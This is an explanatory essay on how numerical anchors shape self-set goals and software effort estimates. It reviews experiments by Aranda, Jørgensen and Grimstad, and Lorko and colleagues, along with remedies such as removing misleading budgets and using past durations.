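Staff may reject a difficult goal that someone else has chosen, but they may choose an easy one if they set their own. To avoid both problems, Hinsz, Kalnbach and Lorentz (1997), in *Using Judgmental Anchors to Establish Challenging Self-Set Goals Without Jeopardizing Commitment*, proposed using an anchor to raise the goals people set for themselves. People rarely notice an anchor's influence, so they may well feel that the resulting goal is their own.

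A convincing test of this proposal has to show that a high anchor raises goals, that commitment does not fall, and that output rises as a result. The second is the hardest to establish, because a small experiment can easily miss a modest loss of commitment. Output could also rise for other reasons. Participants may take a high number as a sign of what the experimenter expects or what other people manage, and either could make them work harder whatever goal they write down.

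Very few experiments seem to anchor people's targets for studying, exercising, saving or generating ideas and then measure what they do. Credit card repayments provide some related evidence, because people choose how much to repay. Harris and Speekenbrink's participants offered to repay less when a mock bill showed a minimum payment, and in another study removing the minimum raised repayments by 70%. But paying a bill takes no sustained effort, so these results show only that a number can change the amount people choose.

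Consumers also set more ambitious targets when they decide how many gym visits or lectures to skip instead of how many to attend. This difference shrinks when people first have a chance to feel better about themselves, which suggests that discomfort about skipping matters more than anchoring. Anchoring could also contribute if people start from full attendance when they count absences and from zero when they count visits.

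### Assigned goals and achievement words

People who are given an anchor still choose their own goal, unlike people who are assigned a goal. A teacher who asks students whether they will write more or fewer than 1,000 words, and then what they will aim for, is anchoring their goals rather than assigning them. Evidence that assigned goals raise performance therefore does not show that anchored goals do, since a student can answer "fewer" and aim for 300. The distinction is less clear in an office, where staff may hear a manager's question as an instruction.

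Researchers have also tried to activate goals without mentioning a number or a target. In 2001, John Bargh and colleagues reported two experiments in which people saw words related to achievement, such as "strive" and "attain", and then did better on a demanding mental task than people who had seen neutral words. They concluded that the words had activated a goal of performing well.

Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013) repeated the procedure with 98 people in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*. They found no effect, and the averages were in the opposite direction. Because the original study had reported a stronger effect after a five-minute delay, they added the delay in a second experiment with 66 people, and again found no evidence that the words helped. *The automated will*, the entry on the 2001 study in FORRT's replication atlas, lists no other replication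 attempt.

Samples of this size could miss a small effect, but the results give little reason to expect much from achievement words. The failures are less relevant to anchored goals. Someone who picks a target of 600 words knows the target and can check progress against it, whereas achievement words were supposed to work without any deliberate choice of goal.

### Estimates of how long work will take

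Researchers have studied anchors much more often in estimates of working time. The anchor is usually something a client or manager has said, such as a hoped-for delivery date, and the estimate often becomes a budget or deadline for the people who do the work.

For *Anchoring and Adjustment in Software Estimation*, a master's thesis at the University of Toronto, Aranda (2005) gave 23 people a ten-page description of a system for analysing trade statistics. About three-quarters of them were computer science graduate students and the rest worked in the software industry. They could use any estimation method and take as long as they liked, and most spent one to two hours. In a separate document, a manager at the client organisation admitted having no experience with software projects but guessed that this one would take about 2 months in one version and about 20 months in another. A control group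 read no guess.

The average estimates were 6.8 months after the low guess, 8.3 months without a guess and 17.4 months after the high one. The medians for the low and high groups were 6 and 16 months, which gives an anchoring index of 10 ÷ 18, or about 0.56. The difference between the low and control groups was not statistically significant, but with only nine and six people in those groups, only a very large difference would have been. The 13 participants who had estimated real projects before followed the same pattern as the rest.

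Participants also said how far off their estimates might be, and the average answer was 26%. Even so, the longest durations the low group considered likely averaged 8.7 months, less than the 12.8-month average for the shortest durations the high group considered likely. Asking for a range did not remove the anchor's effect, because the anchor had moved the whole range.

Jørgensen (2008), in *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimation*, reported a similar result with software professionals at a seminar. Some read that the customer thought 50 hours a reasonable estimate, and others read 1,000 hours. Both groups also read that the customer knew very little about the work and that the figure should not influence their estimates. Estimates averaged 99 hours after the low figure, 456 without a figure and 555 after the high one. Most of the professionals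 said the figure had not influenced them at all.

An absurd anchor can affect estimates as much as a sensible one. In another experiment with software professionals, the median estimate was 160 hours when they knew nothing about the customer's expectations, 100 hours when the customer expected 40, and 60 hours when the customer expected 4.

People at a seminar spend little time on their estimates, and nothing depends on them. Jørgensen and his colleague Stein Grimstad therefore paid 46 software companies, mostly in Eastern Europe and Asia, an average of about $1,500 each to estimate the same five projects. The companies saw this as ordinary paid work, not an experiment. They knew they would not get the contract to build the systems, so they had no reason to give a low estimate to win it.

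For one project, half the companies received a specification that mentioned a preliminary budget of $10,000, enough for about 100 hours of work. According to the specification, the client had set this budget without knowing the real cost and would extend it if necessary. The median estimate was 724 hours with the budget and 956 without it. For another project, the median estimate was 142 hours among companies told that the client expected development to take three weeks, and 214 hours among the others.

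These effects are smaller than the one at the seminar, where the customer's 50 hours moved the average estimate 88% of the way from the control group's figure to the anchor. The $10,000 budget moved the median 27% of the way. The comparison is rough because the projects and anchors were different, but Jørgensen and Grimstad drew a similar conclusion. In *Human Biases in Forecasting of Work-Effort*, they report that wholly irrelevant information had much less influence in the field than in the laboratory, but that information relevant to the work yet misleading about the effort could still have a large influence.

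The three-week deadline may have had a large effect partly because it hinted at what the client wanted. Jørgensen argues that a short schedule should, if anything, increase the total effort, since more people have to work at once and coordinate. But a client who expects a system in three weeks may want a simple one, and a company could reasonably plan for that.

Estimators may also want to please the client. It Will Never Work in Theory (2012), a blog about software engineering research, describes an experiment by Jørgensen and Grimstad with hundreds of paid developers from several countries. The bias was larger among developers whose view of themselves depended more on their relationships with others. They may look harder for hidden messages in the client's remarks or feel a stronger need to give a welcome answer. If so, the anchor partly changes what estimators are willing to say rather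 than what they believe.

A Norwegian public agency once announced an initial budget of €25 million when it invited bids for a software project, and the bids implied costs close to that figure. The project had cost about €80 million when the agency cancelled it. Anchoring may have helped keep the bids near the announced budget, but companies that want a contract have an obvious reason to stay near it whatever they think the work will cost.

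### Whether the estimate changes the work

If an estimate acts as a target, people who have given a low estimate should work faster, or at least finish sooner. Laboratory evidence mostly doesn't support this. In a 2005 study by König, one group considered whether they would need more or less than 30 minutes to find the answers to some questions in a sales catalogue, and another group considered the same question for 90 minutes. The low anchor led to lower estimates, but the two groups took about the same time. Thomas and Handley, in *Anchoring in time estimation*, also changed people's estimates by showing them longer or shorter durations, and the average times their participants took seem to have been similar.

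Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2019), in *Anchoring in Project Duration Estimation*, tested this over three rounds with 93 people in Sydney. In each round, participants estimated how long they would take to correctly judge 400 inequalities between two-digit numbers, and then did the task. Before the first round only, some considered whether they would need more or less than 3 minutes, and others more or less than 20. An exact estimate earned 4.50 Australian dollars, and each second of error reduced this by 5 cents. Participants also earned more for working quickly and less for making mistakes. The table shows medians in seconds.

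| Round | Measure | After 3-minute anchor | No anchor | After 20-minute anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Estimate | 330 | 480 | 890 |
| 1 | Actual time | 683 | 705 | 728 |
| 2 | Estimate | 345 | 600 | 870 |
| 2 | Actual time | 583 | 630 | 646 |
| 3 | Estimate | 420 | 550 | 780 |
| 3 | Actual time | 571 | 571 | 617 |

In the first round, the anchors were 1,020 seconds apart and the median estimates were 560 seconds apart, an anchoring index of about 0.55. The gap was still 360 seconds in the third round, although everyone had done the task twice by then. Participants got no feedback on their times, and those who had seen the high anchor also remembered the last round as taking longer. All groups made about the same number of mistakes.

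The actual times did not differ significantly in any round, and Lorko and colleagues concluded that the anchors had no effect on performance. But the high-anchor group was the slowest in every round, taking about 45 to 65 seconds longer than the low-anchor group. The differences between the average times correspond to a d of about 0.17, which is too small for an experiment with some 30 people per group to distinguish from zero.

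The design also made it hard for participants to use their estimates as targets. The researchers removed every clock from the room and hid the count of correct answers to keep participants from pacing themselves to match their estimates. Participants were paid for speed, so they all had the same reason to hurry. At work, by contrast, an employee who has promised a report by Friday can keep track of the time and may have no reason to finish early.

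When people control their own schedules, their estimates seem to affect when they finish in some cases. In four experiments, Buehler, Peetz and Griffin (*Finishing on time*, 2010) used anchors to lead people to predict that they would finish a task relatively early or late. The predictions affected completion times for tasks that could be done in one continuous session, but not for tasks that took several sessions. Buehler and colleagues suggest that a prediction helps people get started and that its influence fades over a long project.

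This would explain why the laboratory studies found no effect, since the experimenter decides when participants begin. Someone who expects to finish a tax form tonight may start it earlier without filling it in any faster. If this pattern holds for large projects, a client's optimistic number will shorten the plan but not the work, and the project will finish late.

### How anchored targets go wrong

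People can ignore a number rather than adopt it as a goal. A high anchor may pull someone's target beyond their ability, and goal-setting theory does not predict better performance from a goal that a person cannot reach or no longer cares about. A low anchor can do harm without anyone noticing. For example, someone who would have written 600 words may aim for 400 after hearing that 200 would be enough.

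People who do accept the target may cut corners. In a 2004 experiment by Jørgensen and Dag Sjøberg, programmers made more errors when the researchers set the predicted time 40% below the time their earlier work suggested they would need. A client's anchor can plausibly create this much pressure. Software projects take 30 to 40% more effort than estimated on average, so the project that companies estimated at 956 hours without seeing a budget might take about 1,240. The median estimate of 724 hours from companies that had seen the budget would then be about 42% below that.

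Milder pressure may help. Nan and Harter (2009) found that software teams were more productive when clients had negotiated their time estimates down by up to 20% than when clients had not cut them, but productivity tended to fall with larger cuts. The cuts were not assigned at random, and clients may have found it easiest to cut the estimates with the most slack, so the 20% figure is not a safe rule for setting deadlines.

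A target can also change what people report. Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma found that people who miss their goals are more likely to behave dishonestly, for example by claiming to have reached them, according to Program on Negotiation's *The Anchoring Effect and How it Can Impact Your Negotiation*. Rewarding accurate estimates can lower productivity. One company paid bonuses to project leaders for accurate time estimates, and accuracy improved greatly the next year. The leaders had raised their estimates to figures they were almost sure to meet and used the spare time for extra testing, training and documentation. Productivity fell, and the company soon dropped the bonus.

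Keeping a misleading number away from estimators is easier than correcting for it afterwards. *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* (2018) found that a workshop on judgement biases made a considerable difference to developers' later estimates. But Jørgensen and Grimstad, in *Avoiding Irrelevant and Misleading Information When Estimating Development Effort*, conclude that the only really effective remedy is not to see the information.

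Jørgensen recommends that someone other than the estimator first remove the client's budget and other misleading details from the documents. If the resulting estimate is too high for the client, the company should remove functions from the system rather than just lower the estimate, which would not reduce the work.

Estimators can also start from a better number, such as the average time that earlier work took. In the Sydney experiment, the average time people had taken on the task predicted later times better than people's own estimates did, whether or not they had seen an anchor. *Improving the accuracy of project schedules*, by Lorko, Servátka and Zhang, found that giving planners information about past durations reduced bias and made estimates more accurate, regardless of when they received it. Their later article for managers, *A Better Way to Avoid Project Delays* (2025), recommends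 avoiding uninformed anchors and using helpful ones. A past average is less helpful when the earlier jobs differ from the new one, and it includes any delays in those jobs.
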